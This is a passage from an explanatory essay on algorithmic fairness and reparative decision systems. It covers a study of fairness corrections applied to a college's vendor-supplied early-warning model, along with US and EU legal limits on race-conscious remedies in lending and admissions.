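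This answers the claim that only wrongdoers have to act, but it doesn't imply that the lender should lower its cut-off for B. If people can meet the responsibility only by acting together, the lender might do its share by supporting a public housing fund or opening its records to researchers. Lin and Chen accept that the details depend on each party's position, and they mention critics who find Young's account not specific enough.

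They also describe a system that helped within its own field, medicine. Poorer and less educated patients and people of colour report more knee pain than others whose X-rays look equally bad under standard guidelines, which researchers had based mostly on white British patients. A team led by Pierson trained a system to predict the pain patients reported instead of doctors' diagnoses. It explained much more of the difference in pain than the guidelines did, so the X-rays contained signs of damage that the guidelines missed. The guidelines were wrong, and researchers could correct them without favouring any group or judging who owed what to whom. B's low repayment rate is a harder problem because the lender's figures are accurate.

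### Correcting a system bought from a vendor

Many institutions can't use their decision systems to repair past injustice, because they buy the systems from companies that don't let them change the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a public college in Ontario. The college uses an early warning system to identify new students who may not finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer help.

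The researchers had 168,550 student records from 2008 to 2023. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as if they couldn't change it. They then applied six published methods for correcting a system's outputs and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had not used to build the model or set up the corrections. The table shows the two corrections with the largest effects on women and men, with the figure for women first in each cell.

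| | Flagged for help | Successful students correctly left unflagged | Struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12% / 23% | 96.6% / 93.1% | 56% / 41% |
| Equal opportunity | 4% / 9% | 99.8% / 99.5% | 84% / 73% |
| Statistical parity | 51% / 52% | 59.3% / 63.5% | 12% / 12% |

The equal opportunity correction nearly closed the gap between successful women and men, but it did this by flagging far fewer students, so most struggling students would get no call from an adviser. McConvey and colleagues call corrections like this "fairness theatre", meaning that they improve the official measure while students' burdens stay the same or get worse.

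The statistical parity correction missed far fewer struggling students, but it flagged half of the 3,000 new students. Each of the 15 advisers would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The college could act on some of the extra flags if it hired more advisers, so its staffing budget limits what any correction can achieve.

Two other methods favoured the wrong group because the researchers had set them up to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. In the comparison of domestic and international students, both therefore favoured international students, whom the system already predicted to succeed more often (92% against 76%). One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. When the researchers set both methods to favour domestic students instead,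 one narrowed the gap in predictions but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other changed nothing.

It is unclear which prediction counts as a benefit. Being flagged as at risk of failing can stigmatise a student who is doing well, but a struggling student needs the flag to get help. A method that treats "likely to succeed" as the favourable result for everyone will withhold help from some of the students it is meant to favour.

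The evidence comes from one college and a stand-in for the vendor's model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The college's records also count students who transferred to another institution as failures. The study tested parity corrections, not the reparative designs that Davis and colleagues propose. But a reparative design would also have to identify who is disadvantaged and what would help them, and a college can't work that out from the vendor's scores alone. McConvey and colleagues want colleges to negotiate contracts that disclose how vendors built their models, require regular audits and give colleges the right to have the models retrained.

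### How far the law allows it

American law allows only limited repair that takes race into account. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. The Court has also accepted that an institution may sometimes use race to remedy identified instances of illegal discrimination, but not to remedy discrimination in society at large. Ho and Xiang's narrow approach fits this distinction much better than *Algorithmic Reparation* does.

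Lenders have had more legal room to address past injustice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race or sex, but makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that might otherwise not get credit. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (So and D'Ignazio, 2023) uses a predictive model to estimate that nationwide programmes for black borrowers would be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as other existing kinds of programme. The estimate concerns the gap between groups, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would reach the poorest black families.

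The Trump administration has been closing this route. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed new limits on the programmes as part of a wider rewrite of its lending rules. After completing the rewrite in 2026, it withdrew its earlier advice on how to run the programmes, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. In August 2026 seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) described the agencies' action as forbidding the programmes and found that some banks had already ended theirs. Agency guidance can't repeal the exception that Congress wrote into the Act, but a bank that relies on that exception now takes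 a much greater legal risk.

The courts may reverse some of this. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau over its new rules. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

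European Union law is more open to repair in principle. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment, education and services offered to the public, allows but doesn't require member states to adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if they also consider his individual circumstances, but it has rejected automatic preferences. A 2022 directive on company boards follows this pattern, with targets that large listed companies had to meet by 30 June 2026. The AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps auditors find gaps between groups, but it doesn't authorise a lower cut-off for one group.

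### What would settle the dispute

One factual question is whether a given sum does more good through lending decisions or outside them. A city with a reparations fund too small for everyone eligible could test this by using a lottery to decide which families get a down payment grant, cash, a loan under a relaxed cut-off, or nothing. The fund would cover the lender's losses on the loans, and each form of help would cost the same per family. Researchers would record every family's wealth and history of exclusion at the start, then follow them for ten years. If the relaxed cut-off mainly helped families who were already fairly well off, while cash helped the poorest, the case for repair through lending would be much weaker.

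Researchers couldn't use a lottery to test whether governments do less to repair past injustice when lenders and universities try to repair it. They would have to compare government spending on schools and housing before and after institutions in some places adopted such preferences. Places that adopt them probably differ politically from places that don't, so the answer would be less certain.

Even complete results would not settle disagreements about values. Hellman and Eidelson, for example, could still differ over whether past injustice gives an applicant a stronger claim to a loan than equally bad luck does. People who agree on every figure in the admissions table can still disagree about whether a higher standing for the minority justifies the disadvantage to majority applicants from the poor region.
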